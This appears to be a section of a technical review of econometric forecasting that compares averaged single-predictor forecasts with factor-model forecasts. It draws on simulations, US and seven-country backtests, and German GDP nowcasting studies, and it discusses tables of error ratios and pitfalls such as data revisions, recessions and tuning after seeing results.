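Huang and Lee left factor forecasts out of their simulations because two predictors leave little to average and almost nothing to compress. Elliott and colleagues tested their averages of $k$-predictor regressions, where $k=1$ is the mean combination, on eight predictors and 100 observations. Every pair of predictors had the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.95. The best $k$ was three or four when the correlation was low and fell to one or two as it rose. The best $k$ was smaller still when only four of the eight predictors mattered.

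Their theoretical results for eight predictors show the same dependence on correlation. The mean combination has a lower expected loss than ridge regression, whatever the penalty, when the correlation exceeds about 0.85, while ridge regression mostly does better below 0.6.

They did not test a factor forecast, but the earlier formulas can supply one. Suppose each of the eight predictors has a true slope of one tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and the forecaster has 100 observations. The table shows how far each method's MSFE exceeds the noise variance, ignoring the small error from estimating the factor.

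| Correlation | Mean combination | One-factor forecast | Full regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 9.6% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 3.0% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 1% | 8% |

Equal slopes are close to the best case for the factor forecast. If only four of the eight predictors matter, its lead over the combination at a correlation of 0.5 falls from 2.9% to 2.0%. The combination is clearly better only when the predictors are unrelated and have no common factor.

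### A hundred predictors

Boot and Nibbering (2016) ran a larger comparison in *Forecasting Using Random Subspace Methods*, with 100 predictors, 200 observations and 10,000 replications. Their *random subset* forecast averages 1,000 regressions, each on $k$ randomly drawn predictors. It approximates the average over all possible subsets, and with $k=1$ it is in effect the mean combination. They compared it with a regression on the first $k$ principal components, among other methods.

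In one group of experiments, the target depended on 10, 50 or all 100 of the predictors, which were loosely correlated. In another, it depended on ten principal components of the predictors, either the ten largest or numbers 46 to 55. Each nonzero slope was 0.5, 1 or 2 times $\sigma/\sqrt T$, which is roughly the standard error of a slope in a single-predictor regression. These sizes are labeled weak, medium and strong in the table, which gives MSFE ratios against the historical mean, with the best $k$ in brackets.

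| Target depends on | Method | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 predictors | Random subsets | 0.97 (2) | 0.87 (8) | 0.64 (21) |
| | Principal components | 1.25 (1) | 1.06 (1) | 0.93 (7) |
| All 100 predictors | Random subsets | 0.71 (16) | 0.42 (35) | 0.19 (56) |
| | Principal components | 0.98 (2) | 0.66 (29) | 0.27 (59) |
| Ten largest components | Random subsets | 0.96 (9) | 0.84 (28) | 0.58 (60) |
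| | Principal components | 0.99 (2) | 0.30 (10) | 0.08 (10) |
| Components 46 to 55 | Random subsets | 1.00 (1) | 0.98 (4) | 0.92 (16) |
| | Principal components | 1.50 (1) | 1.18 (1) | 1.06 (1) |

Boot and Nibbering picked the best $k$ after seeing the results, which a real forecaster cannot do, so the methods look better than they would in practice. They also left out the noise in the period being forecast, since no method can predict it, and this exaggerates the gaps between methods. Even a ratio of 1.50 here reflects only the error from estimating one useless slope, about 0.5% of the noise variance.

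When the target depended on the predictors directly, random subsets beat principal components in every setting, including those with 50 useful predictors. This design puts factor forecasts at a disadvantage because it has no pervasive factor. The signal is spread over all the components, so the regression has to estimate dozens of slopes without shrinkage to capture it.

But most of the subset method's success came from using many predictors at a time. The mean combination keeps only about 2% of the signal when 100 predictors are this loosely correlated. By the earlier algebra, its ratio would be between 0.96 and 0.98 in the six settings with 10 or 100 useful predictors, however strong the signal. It would therefore beat principal components when 10 predictors matter and their slopes are weak or medium, roughly tie when all 100 have weak slopes, and lose in the other three settings.

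The gaps between methods are easier to judge when the MSFE includes the noise. With all 100 predictors useful and medium slopes, the MSFE is about $1.21\sigma^2$ for the best random subsets, $1.34\sigma^2$ for principal components, $1.49\sigma^2$ for the mean combination and $1.51\sigma^2$ for the historical mean.

Principal components forecast best by a wide margin when the target depended on the ten largest components and the slopes were medium or strong. With weak slopes they barely beat the historical mean, even though a ten-factor model was exactly right, because the error from estimating ten weak slopes was about as large as the gain from including them. Ridge regression had a ratio of 0.72 in that setting.

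When the target depended on components 46 to 55, random subsets were the only method of the six that beat the historical mean. With weak slopes the best subset size was one, which makes the method in effect the mean combination. Its ratio was 0.998, so it gained almost nothing, but it avoided the error from estimating a useless factor's slope.

### Too few factors

A factor forecast can also fail even when the predictors have a few strong factors. *Sufficient Forecasting Using Factor Models* (2015) describes a simulation in which five factors drive the predictors and three of them predict the target, with slopes of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. A forecast from the first principal component alone did very poorly, because the mix of factors that explains the most variation in the predictors is not the mix that predicts the target.

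The mean combination would not do much better than one principal component in a setting like this. Suppose the five factors and the series-specific noise each account for a sixth of the predictors' variance. With many predictors, the combination keeps a sixth of every factor's effect and loses 69% of the predictable variance. One principal component captures a fifth of the predictable variance on average and loses 80%. Five components lose accuracy only through error in estimating five slopes, so the remedy is to use more factors.

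Hillebrand, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Using the Entire Yield Curve in Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tried a different remedy by extracting the principal components from the single-predictor forecasts instead of from the predictors. They illustrate this with a small constructed data set of five predictors, in which the predictor that varies most matters least for the target. The ordinary factor method's sum of squared errors is 1.8 times theirs with one component and 3.6 times theirs with two.

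Their main simulation had 50 predictors, 200 observations and three true factors. They varied the noise, the correlation between predictors, the persistence of the factors and the number of components, and ran 1,000 replications of each setting. Extracting components from the forecasts helped most when the predictors were only weakly correlated, and the advantage disappeared when they were almost perfectly correlated. As the noise increased, the advantage shrank with one or two components but grew with three or four, which were enough to capture every true factor.

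That last result is suspicious, because the ordinary factor model is then correct, which leaves little room for improvement. Hillebrand and colleagues measured errors on the data they used for estimation, and a method that uses the target to form its components can fit the target's noise. For example, if 50 predictors are unrelated to each other and all useless, the one that fits best over 200 observations will typically explain about 3% of the target's variance in that sample, against 0.5% for one picked without using the target. None of that fit carries over to new data. The simulation therefore shows when the two kinds of component differ, but not which one forecasts better.

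## Backtests on US macroeconomic data

With real data, nobody knows the best possible forecast, so a backtest can only rank the methods against each other and a simple benchmark. Stock and Watson's 131-series comparison is a good starting point because it tests the mean combination and the factor forecast on the same predictors, targets and dates.

### Nine series from 1974 to 2003

Stock and Watson forecast nine variables 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, which gives 36 cases. The variables are four measures of real activity, two interest rates and three price indexes. For income, production and employment, they forecast average growth over the horizon, and for unemployment and interest rates, they forecast the change. For prices, they forecast average inflation over the horizon minus the current month's inflation, so they are predicting whether inflation will rise or fall.

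They produced 52 forecasts for every case by varying the number of lags, the number of factors and other settings, and reported 14 that represented the rest well. Their mean combination averages one regression per predictor, each with up to 12 lags of the predictor and 12 of the target. Their factor forecast uses up to ten principal components and the target's own past values. They used the Akaike criterion to choose the lags and the number of factors again at every forecast date.

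The table gives MSFE ratios with the mean combination as the benchmark.

| Target | Factors, 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Autoregression, 1 month | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Industrial production | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| Employment | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
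| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Ten-year Treasury bond rate | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Producer prices | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Consumer prices | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.19 |

The factor forecast beat the mean combination in 29 of the 36 cases, but the average gain was small, with a ratio of 0.96. The autoregression did worse than the combination in all 36 cases, with an average ratio of 1.10.

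The factor forecast's advantage is mostly at short horizons. Relative to the autoregression, the combination's average ratio falls with the horizon, from 0.95 at one month to 0.92, 0.91 and 0.87. The factor forecast's ratios are 0.89, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.87. At 12 months the two methods tie on average, but their results for individual series differ widely. For consumer prices, factors cut the typical error (the root of the MSFE) from 1.59 percentage points to about 1.39. For industrial production, they raised it from 3.40 points to about 3.94, which is worse than the autoregression.

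The loss on industrial production probably comes from reacting too strongly to the factors. Stock and Watson also tried a version that accounts for the noise in each series, and its correlation across series, when estimating the factors. Its ratio for industrial production at 12 months was 1.04, compared with 1.34 for the standard version. On average over all cases, its forecasts also responded much less to the predictors.

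They measured this response by splitting the variance of each forecast into a part that comes from the target's own past and a part that comes from the predictors. The predictors' part was 32% of the target's variance for the standard factor forecast, 15% for the noise-adjusted version and 2% for the mean combination. The combination is therefore close to an autoregression, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with the autoregression's. (Even the 2% is uncertain, since the autoregression also scored 2%, because its coefficients drifted over time in a way that happened to line up with the predictors.)

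The algebra implies this heavy shrinkage. A variance of 2% against 32% corresponds to a response about a quarter as strong, close to the 30% in the earlier one-factor example. Such a small response still lowered the MSFE by about 9% relative to the autoregression, because when a method shrinks this much, each movement in its forecast signals a larger movement in the target.

### Weights, subperiods and windows

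Stock and Watson also tested a combination that gives more weight to regressions that fit past data better, and they used past forecasts to estimate how strong this preference should be. One month ahead, it beat equal weights by 7% to 12% for the four activity series, and for personal income it also beat the factor forecast (0.88 against 0.96). Twelve months ahead, it did worse than equal weights for eight of the nine targets. Its average ratio over all cases was 1.05. It also differed from the equal-weight combination in using a fixed four lags in its regressions. Its weaker results at twelve months make sense, though, because the formula for the weights treats every month as separate evidence. Twelve-month growth rates in neighbouring months are nearly the same, so the formula overstates how much evidence the data provide about which regression is best.

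The factor forecast lost its average lead over the combination in the second half of the evaluation period, which begins around 1989. Its average ratio to the combination rose from 0.96 in the first half to 1.00 in the second. It still beat the combination in 69% of second-half cases, so a few large losses must have offset many small wins. The noise-adjusted version's ratio rose from 0.94 to 1.14, while the autoregression's fell from 1.12 to 1.07.

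The estimation window also matters. Switching from all past data to the latest 120 months raised the combination's MSFE by about 5% and the factor forecast's by about 14%, enough to turn the factor forecast's 4% average lead into a deficit of about the same size. Part of this reversal may come from the design, since the factor forecast had only 60 randomly chosen predictors in the short-window runs, but theory also implies that short samples favour the combination.

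### Which studies included combination

Stock and Watson's 2002 diffusion-index study, which made factor forecasts popular, did not compare them with combined forecasts. Its benchmarks were autoregressions, small vector autoregressions (systems in which a few series forecast one another), leading-indicator models and, for inflation, the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. Beating these benchmarks shows that the predictors contain useful information, but a simple average of single-predictor forecasts might have extracted it just as well.

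Stock and Watson's 2006 handbook chapter covers forecast combination, factor models and Bayesian model averaging. Its example uses 130 predictors to forecast only the growth of industrial production. One target is too few to show which method is better in general, and this one is an especially poor one to generalize from, because in the 131-series comparison the factor forecast of industrial production was 9% better at one month and 34% worse at twelve.

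In *Forecasting Inflation*, Stock and Watson (1999) tested whether any of 189 other indicators could forecast US inflation better than the Phillips curve. They forecast inflation over the next 12 months, for dates from January 1970 to September 1996. Interest rates and commodity prices did not help. Measures of money helped slightly in some periods but made forecasts of consumer prices much worse in the 1970s and early 1980s. Only measures of real activity consistently improved the forecasts, and the best was an index built from 61 of them. The journal version of the paper uses an index of 168 indicators.

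The activity index is in effect a one-factor forecast from a hand-picked group of predictors. Its success fits the earlier result that both methods do better without irrelevant series, and here economic reasoning helped choose the group. The study's combinations work differently from the mean combination. To check whether an indicator adds anything, Stock and Watson estimated the weight $\lambda$ in

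$$\pi_{t+12} = \lambda f^{x}_t + (1-\lambda) f^{u}_t + \varepsilon_{t+12},$$

where $\pi_{t+12}$ is inflation over the next 12 months, $f^x_t$ is the forecast from the indicator and $f^u_t$ is the forecast from unemployment. If $\lambda$ is zero, the indicator adds nothing to unemployment, and if it is one, unemployment adds nothing to the indicator. Many of the estimates were significantly above zero, and combining the new forecasts with the Phillips curve improved accuracy further. But a weighted average of two forecasts is a different thing from the average of 189, so this result does not show how the index compares with a mean combination.

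The gains also depend on the period. Forecasts based on unemployment beat the autoregression by a large margin only for consumer prices between 1970 and 1983. In a later study, Stock and Watson wrote that over the previous 15 years it had been very hard for any model with extra predictors to beat the best model that used inflation alone.

### The 2012 shrinkage study

In *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012), Stock and Watson asked whether five factors were enough. They forecast 143 quarterly US series one, two and four quarters ahead, using data from 1960 to 2008. The forecasts covered 1985 to 2008 and used a rolling window of about 100 quarters. The benchmark used the first five principal components. The main alternatives used 50 components and shrank each coefficient by an amount that depended on its t-statistic, so components with a clear link to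 the target kept most of their coefficient and the others lost most of it.

For the typical series, all four shrinkage methods forecast less accurately than five factors, with a median root mean squared error 1% to 5% higher at all three horizons. Stock and Watson concluded that it will be difficult to improve systematically on factor forecasts with any fixed linear function of the principal components.

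The average of the forecasts from single-predictor regressions is such a function, but they did not include it. Their result does not quite cover it, because the average shrinks each component according to its share of the predictors' variance, whereas their methods do so according to its relationship with the target.

The autoregression may be a better guide to how the combination would have done. The median ratio of the five-factor forecast's MSFE to the autoregression's was about 0.99 one quarter ahead, 1.02 two quarters ahead and 1.04 four quarters ahead, so the two were about equally accurate. In the second half of the 131-series comparison, the mean combination's MSFE was about 7% below the autoregression's. With the same advantage here, the combination would have beaten the five-factor forecast for the typical series at every horizon. This is a rough guess, because the 143 targets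 include stock prices and exchange rates, which no method forecast well.

Factor forecasts did much better for some kinds of series than for others. For unemployment rates, their median MSFE was about a third lower than the autoregression's at two and four quarters. For industrial production series, their median MSFE was about 10% higher than the autoregression's at four quarters. The 131-series comparison had the same split at 12 months, where factor forecasts did 18% better than the autoregression for unemployment and 7% worse for industrial production.

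### Comparisons on FRED-MD and FRED-QD

Researchers now mostly use FRED-MD and its quarterly counterpart FRED-QD, both from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A common source makes results easier to compare, though studies still use different targets, windows and benchmarks.

In *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment* (2017), Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic used 134 monthly series to forecast industrial production, employment, two measures of inflation, the S&P 500 and two exchange rates. Their forecasts cover 1970 to 2014, with a rolling window of about 120 months and an autoregression as the benchmark. They tested 19 individual models and several ways of averaging their forecasts, and concluded that averaging works best for industrial production and employment.

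The success of their simple average is not evidence for averaging single-predictor forecasts, because it combines all 19 models, many of which are factor models. The closest method to the mean combination in their study is a subset regression that uses one predictor at a time and averages over predictors. The table compares this method's ratios with those from Stock and Watson's study, with the autoregression as the benchmark in both.

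| Target and horizon | Mean combination, 1974–2003 | Factors, 1974–2003 | One predictor at a time, 1970–2014 | Factors, 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Employment, 1 month | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Employment, 12 months | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

In the later study, factor forecasts beat combined forecasts in every comparison, often by a wide margin. For industrial production a year ahead, this reverses Stock and Watson's ranking of the two methods, although the country, the target and most of the predictors are the same.

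Some of the difference comes from the regressions Leroux and colleagues used, which include only the latest value of the target, while the benchmark autoregression can use several. Employment growth depends on more than its latest value, which probably explains why the average of one-predictor forecasts did 9% worse than the autoregression one month ahead. The short window is a less likely explanation, since it should have hurt the factor forecasts more. Leroux and colleagues also chose the number of factors with BIC, which picks fewer than the Akaike criterion does. This may have prevented the overreaction that hurt Stock and Watson's factor forecast at long horizons. The period Leroux and colleagues studied also includes the recession of 2007 to 2009. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most.

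Leroux and colleagues also found that the factor forecast's gains over the autoregression for industrial production were significant at the 5% level at every horizon. They used the ordinary test, which rarely rejects a small model when it is nested in a larger one, so the evidence for these gains is stronger than it appears. They did not test the factor forecast against the average of one-predictor forecasts.

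For inflation, however, a two-parameter model that uses only inflation's own past gave the best forecasts, and the methods with many predictors did worse than the autoregression. But in the 131-series comparison, factors were at their best for consumer prices a year ahead.

### Forecasting GDP years ahead

Moramarco (2021), in *Financial-cycle ratios and multi-year predictions of GDP*, compared the two methods on 262 quarterly series, most of them from FRED-QD. The forecasts of US GDP cover 1990 to 2017 at horizons of one, three and five years. The combinations average forecasts from small vector autoregressions, each with GDP growth and one predictor. The table gives MSFE ratios against an autoregression.

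| Method | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean combination | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Combination with BIC-based weights | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Factor model | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| Large Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Vector autoregression with a lasso penalty | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Liabilities-to-income ratio of unincorporated businesses | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
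| House-price-to-rent ratio, adjusted for the business cycle | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The mean combination and the factor model forecast about equally well at one year. The factor model's ratios are too favourable, because Moramarco chose the number of factors that forecast best at each horizon, while the combination had no such setting to choose. Even with this advantage, the factor model did worse than the autoregression at three years. The same caution applies to the *lasso* (a machine-learning method that sets many coefficients to zero) and the Bayesian model, since Moramarco reported the best penalty for each horizon.

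Averaging diluted good forecasts at the three- and five-year horizons. One predictor on its own cut the MSFE by two-thirds at three years, but the average of nearly 250 single-predictor forecasts was no better than the autoregression. Weighting by BIC did not identify the good predictors either.

Moramarco ranked all 262 predictors by their errors over 1990 to 2017, so a forecaster in 1990 could not have known that the two ratios would be among the most accurate. The house-price ratio came from a 2015 article, so no forecaster was using it in this form before the crash of 2008. In the ratios' favour, both also ranked among the best in sample, and Moramarco found that their accuracy did not depend only on the financial crisis. But at a five-year horizon, 28 years of forecasts contain fewer than six periods that do not overlap.

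### Revised data

All of these studies use data that forecasters did not have at the time. Leroux and colleagues used the latest revisions because real-time records did not exist for every series, and Moramarco used the June 2018 release of FRED-QD for forecasts dated as early as 1985. The backtests also treat every series as known up to the forecast date, although stock prices are available immediately and industrial production for a month is published weeks after the month ends.

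Errors in the first published figures probably hurt the autoregression most, because it depends on the latest values of one series. The combination and the factor forecast use many series, so unrelated errors largely cancel. Backtests on revised data may therefore understate how much these two methods improve on the autoregression. The effect on how they rank against each other is harder to guess. The factor forecast responds more strongly to the predictors, so it could lose more accuracy if the first figures for many series are wrong in the same direction.

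Backtests can also use future information in less obvious ways. Economists often measure economic slack by removing a trend from output, and the usual trend estimates use later data as well as earlier data. In their 1999 inflation study, Stock and Watson used a trend estimate that used no later data. A researcher who took the measure of slack from a published series could easily overlook this problem.

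### Recessions and the choice of period

Forecast errors are largest around recessions, so a few recessions can decide which method has the lower MSFE. The United States had five recessions between mid-1974 and 2003, counting the one already under way at the start, and only three between 1990 and 2017. Having many cases in a results table adds little evidence beyond these few recessions, because the cases are related. For example, Stock and Watson's 36 cases include three price indexes that move together and three activity series that fall in the same recessions, and the 6- and 12-month forecasts cover overlapping periods.

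Leroux and colleagues scored their forecasts separately for recessions and other times. For industrial production, a factor model was best in recessions at all seven horizons, with ratios between 0.48 and 0.64. Outside recessions, an average of regressions with 10 or 20 predictors was best at every horizon except 12 months. For employment, factor models were best in recessions at six of the seven horizons, and averages of forecasts were best at other times.

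A forecaster cannot switch methods as soon as a recession starts, because its official dates come out long afterwards. Still, the pattern suggests that factor forecasts will do relatively better in samples with more or deeper recessions. They react more strongly when many series fall together, while the mean combination stays close to the autoregression.

The results also differ before and after the mid-1980s, when US output and inflation became much steadier. In the 1999 study, the typical error of the inflation forecasts fell by more than 40% from 1970–1983 to 1984–1996. In the 2012 study, the five-factor forecast beat the autoregression one quarter ahead for 85 of 143 series between 1985 and 2008, compared with more than three-quarters of them over the whole period from 1960. The longer comparison is not a true backtest, since Stock and Watson had to estimate the coefficients partly from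 later data. But the weaker result after 1985 is consistent with the 131-series study, in which the factor forecast's lead over the combination also faded.

US employment fell by about 14% in April 2020, or roughly 175 percentage points at an annual rate. In the 1974–2003 backtest, the mean combination's typical error for employment growth one month ahead was 2.16 points. A single error of 150 points adds as much to the sum of squared errors as about 4,800 months, or 400 years, of typical errors. Any MSFE that includes April 2020 therefore mostly measures which method happened to be less wrong about the lockdowns. Liu and Vasnev left 2020 to 2022 out of their main results for a similar reason. Using absolute errors or the median squared error would also reduce the month's influence.

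### Many methods and one history

Researchers have tried hundreds of methods on the single record of the US economy since 1959. Suppose 24 methods are equally accurate and luck moves each one's MSFE ratio independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best will look about 6 points better than average. The effect is smaller for real methods because their forecasts are correlated, but it is still a problem when the reported winner leads by 2% or 3%.

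Small choices within a method can also matter more than the choice of method. In the 131-series study, Stock and Watson tested *bagging*, a machine-learning method that repeatedly resamples the data, picks the significant predictors each time and averages the results. Its average ratio to the mean combination was 1.54 with the usual 5% significance threshold and 1.28 with a 1% threshold. That change is several times larger than the factor forecast's 4% lead over the combination. In the 1999 study, including food and energy prices and the price controls of the 1970s made the inflation forecasts worse, even though earlier work had found that these variables helped explain inflation and they were statistically significant over the full sample. For much of the backtest, there was too little data to estimate their coefficients well.

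Luck and tuning cannot explain the largest gaps, which are between the full regression and the mean combination. The full regression's MSFE averaged 2.16 times the combination's and was higher in all 36 cases and in both halves of the period. For activity and prices, the combination beat the autoregression every time, and the autoregression's MSFE was 11% to 12% higher on average. That is hard to attribute to chance, even though the cases overlap. For the two interest rates, the autoregression's MSFE was only about 4% higher, which could be luck. The factor forecast's lead over the combination is less consistent. It reversed for industrial production at long horizons, disappeared on average in the second half of the period, and was much larger in Leroux and colleagues' study.

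## Evidence from other countries and from nowcasting

The US backtests all cover the same few recessions. Data from other countries add more histories, but these are not independent because recessions often hit several countries at once. The data also provide a stricter test of the mean combination, which beat the autoregression in every case of the 131-series comparison.

### Predictors that stop working

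Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested up to 43 predictors in each of seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. Most of the predictors were asset prices, such as interest rates, stock prices and exchange rates.

Good predictors often stopped working. The best-known example is the term spread, a long-term interest rate minus a short-term one. When a central bank tightens policy, short-term rates rise, the spread shrinks, and the economy usually slows. In Stock and Watson's 2000 draft of *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, forecasts of US industrial production growth from this spread were much more accurate than those from an autoregression between 1971 and 1984, but much less accurate between 1985 and 1999.

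Another spread, between the interest rates on companies' short-term debt and on Treasury bills, forecast output well in the 1960s and 1970s but did not rise sharply before the 1990–91 recession. Friedman and Kuttner attribute this partly to the recession's largely nonmonetary causes and partly to unrelated changes in the market for company debt.

Stock and Watson found the same pattern across their predictors, not just in these two examples. Whether a predictor beat the autoregression in a later period seemed to be independent of whether it had done so earlier. Significance tests on past data did little to identify which predictors would be reliable. A forecaster therefore had little reason to expect the predictor with the best record to keep its lead.

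Yet the median of the asset-price forecasts of output growth was reliably more accurate than the autoregression, even though the forecasts that went into it were not. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $e$ be the autoregression's error, scaled so that its mean square is 1, and let $d_i$ be the difference between forecast $i$ and the autoregression's forecast. Then

$$\text{MSFE}_i = 1 - 2c_i + v_i,$$

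where $c_i$ is the average product of $e$ and $d_i$, and $v_i$ is the average square of $d_i$. The first of these measures how far the predictor moves the forecast in the right direction, and the second is the price of moving it at all. When a forecaster takes the mean of many forecasts, the benefit stays at its average value, but the price falls because the differences partly cancel.

Suppose $c_i = 0.02$ and $v_i = 0.06$ for each of 40 forecasts, so that each is 2% worse than the autoregression. If the differences have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, averaging cuts $v$ from 0.06 to 0.013, and the mean combination is 2.7% better than the autoregression. The predictors only need to be slightly useful on average, so the forecaster does not need to know which ones are working at the moment.

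### Combinations in seven countries

*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) extended this work to many ways of combining forecasts, with up to 73 predictors per country. The single-predictor forecasts were again unstable, and on average worse than an autoregression. The combinations often beat it, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson noted that this last result is hard to explain if the economy's relationships are stable.

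Weigt and Wilfling (2018), in *An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling*, reprint the MSFE ratios for four of the combinations. The targets are growth in real GDP and in industrial production over the next two, four and eight quarters. The French GDP series is too short, which leaves 39 cases. The forecasts cover the early 1980s to the late 1990s.

One of the four methods is the mean combination. The other three use weights that drift over time at a speed controlled by a setting. The ratios in the table are averages, with the autoregression as the benchmark.

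| Combination | All 39 cases | Italy and Japan | Other five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Drifting weights, slow (0.1) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Drifting weights, medium (0.2) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Drifting weights, fast (0.4) | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.16 |

The slowest-changing weights did best overall, and faster-changing ones did steadily worse. Weigt and Wilfling describe the drifting-weight schemes as the best performers in Stock and Watson's study, which also included factor forecasts.

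Nearly all of the advantage of drifting weights comes from Italy and Japan. In the other five countries, the slow weights and the mean were about equally accurate. For Italian GDP eight quarters ahead, the slow weights had a ratio of 0.32, against 0.96 for the mean. A gap this large suggests the single-predictor forecasts made the same error year after year. Growth slowed in both countries over this period, so the forecasts were probably too high. Estimated weights can remove this shared bias if they are allowed to sum to less than one. Elsewhere, that flexibility reduced accuracy. For UK GDP eight quarters ahead, the ratio was 1.06 for the mean, 1.53 for the slow weights and 2.31 for the fast ones.

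The mean combination performed less well than the US backtests suggest. It beat the autoregression in 25 of the 39 cases, tied in 3 and lost in 11. Its average ratio was 0.91 for the United States and 0.995 for the other six countries, so it barely improved on the autoregression outside the United States. In France it was 9% worse.

The US combination averaged 63 forecasts, compared with 25 to 41 elsewhere, but this probably explains little of its better performance. In the arithmetic above, going from 40 forecasts to 63 improves the ratio by less than 0.1 percentage points. The US predictors may have been better, or the US autoregression easier to beat.

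In most countries, however, the mean combination did not make forecasts worse, while putting the predictors into one model often did. Weigt and Wilfling forecast the same targets directly from vector autoregressions of three sizes. With constant coefficients, the average loss was 33% higher than the mean combination's for the smallest system, 38% for the medium one and 62% for the largest. With coefficients that could drift, the largest system's loss was more than three times the mean combination's. The losses were higher because these models estimate many coefficients from about a hundred quarters of data.

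Weigt and Wilfling propose predicting the errors of the single-predictor forecasts from past errors, correcting each forecast, and then averaging. Liu and Vasnev's method is similar, but it corrects the combination's error and had trouble with errors that forecasters would not yet know. Weigt and Wilfling use only errors known at the forecast date. With one fixed specification for all countries, their correction lowered the mean combination's average loss by 5.1% when the error model's coefficients could drift, and raised it by 3.9% when they could not. The version with drifting coefficients improved the forecast in only 21 of the 39 cases. Weigt and Wilfling also report a gain of 18%, but they got it by picking the best specification for each case after seeing the results.

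### Forecasting the current quarter

Official GDP figures come out weeks after a quarter ends, so a central bank that wants to know current growth has to estimate it. Economists call this *nowcasting*. Forecasters use monthly or daily indicators that already cover part of the quarter and update the estimate as new figures arrive.

GDP is quarterly, but most indicators are monthly. The indicators come out with different delays, so the latest rows of the data table have gaps, which forecasters call a *ragged edge*. In early March 2008, for instance, a forecaster in Germany had interest rates up to February but industrial production only up to January.

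Single-indicator regressions handle both problems easily. The usual tool is the *MIDAS* regression (short for mixed-data sampling), which relates quarterly growth directly to monthly values:

$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\sum_{k=0}^{K} b_k\, x_{t-k/3} + \varepsilon_{t+h}, \qquad b_k = \frac{\exp(\theta_1 k+\theta_2 k^2)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta_1 j+\theta_2 j^2)}.$$

Here $x_{t-k/3}$ is the indicator's value $k$ months before its latest figure. Two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, set all the lag weights, so the regression can use a year of monthly data without estimating a dozen coefficients. Each regression starts from its own indicator's latest figure, so if industrial production comes out a month later than interest rates, its regression forecasts one month further ahead. The forecaster then averages the forecasts as usual.

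Extracting factors takes more work, because principal components require data with no missing values. A simple fix is to shift each series down until its latest value is in the last row. But this pairs, for example, January's industrial production with February's interest rates, and the pairing changes whenever the pattern of missing figures changes. The forecaster can instead model how the factors move over time and use a Kalman smoother, an algorithm that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. This keeps the dates aligned but relies on the model being approximately correct. The forecaster then uses the monthly factors in a MIDAS regression in place of the single indicator.

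### German GDP, 2000 to 2007

Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher (2009), in *Pooling versus model selection for nowcasting with many predictors*, compared the two approaches on German GDP with 111 monthly indicators. The data start in 1992 and the forecasts cover the 32 quarters from 2000 to 2007. They used revised figures, but at every date they removed the values a forecaster would not yet have had, which most of the US backtests did not do.

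They estimated 222 single-indicator models (each indicator with and without past GDP) and 168 factor models, which differed in the number of factors, the estimation method and whether they used past GDP. The table gives MSFE ratios relative to a forecast equal to the average of past GDP growth. Each column is for a different forecast date.

| Method | Same quarter, month 3 | Month 2 | Month 1 | Quarter before, month 3 | Month 2 | Month 1 |
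|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of single-indicator forecasts | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The same, weighted by recent errors | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Mean of factor forecasts | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| The same, weighted by recent errors | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Mean of all 390 forecasts | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
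| One indicator, chosen by BIC | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| One factor model, chosen by Bai-Ng criteria (best of four versions) | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 0.77 |

The averaged factor forecasts were more accurate than the averaged single-indicator forecasts at five of the six dates under each weighting scheme, equal weights and weights based on recent errors. But these averages combine 168 factor models, and most people use "factor forecast" to mean a forecast from one model. Choosing one model with the Bai-Ng criteria would have given much worse forecasts. Across the four versions and six dates, such forecasts beat the average of past growth in only 7 of 24 cases, whereas the mean of the single-indicator forecasts beat or matched it at every date. Averaging improved both kinds of forecast, and it improved the factor forecasts a great deal.

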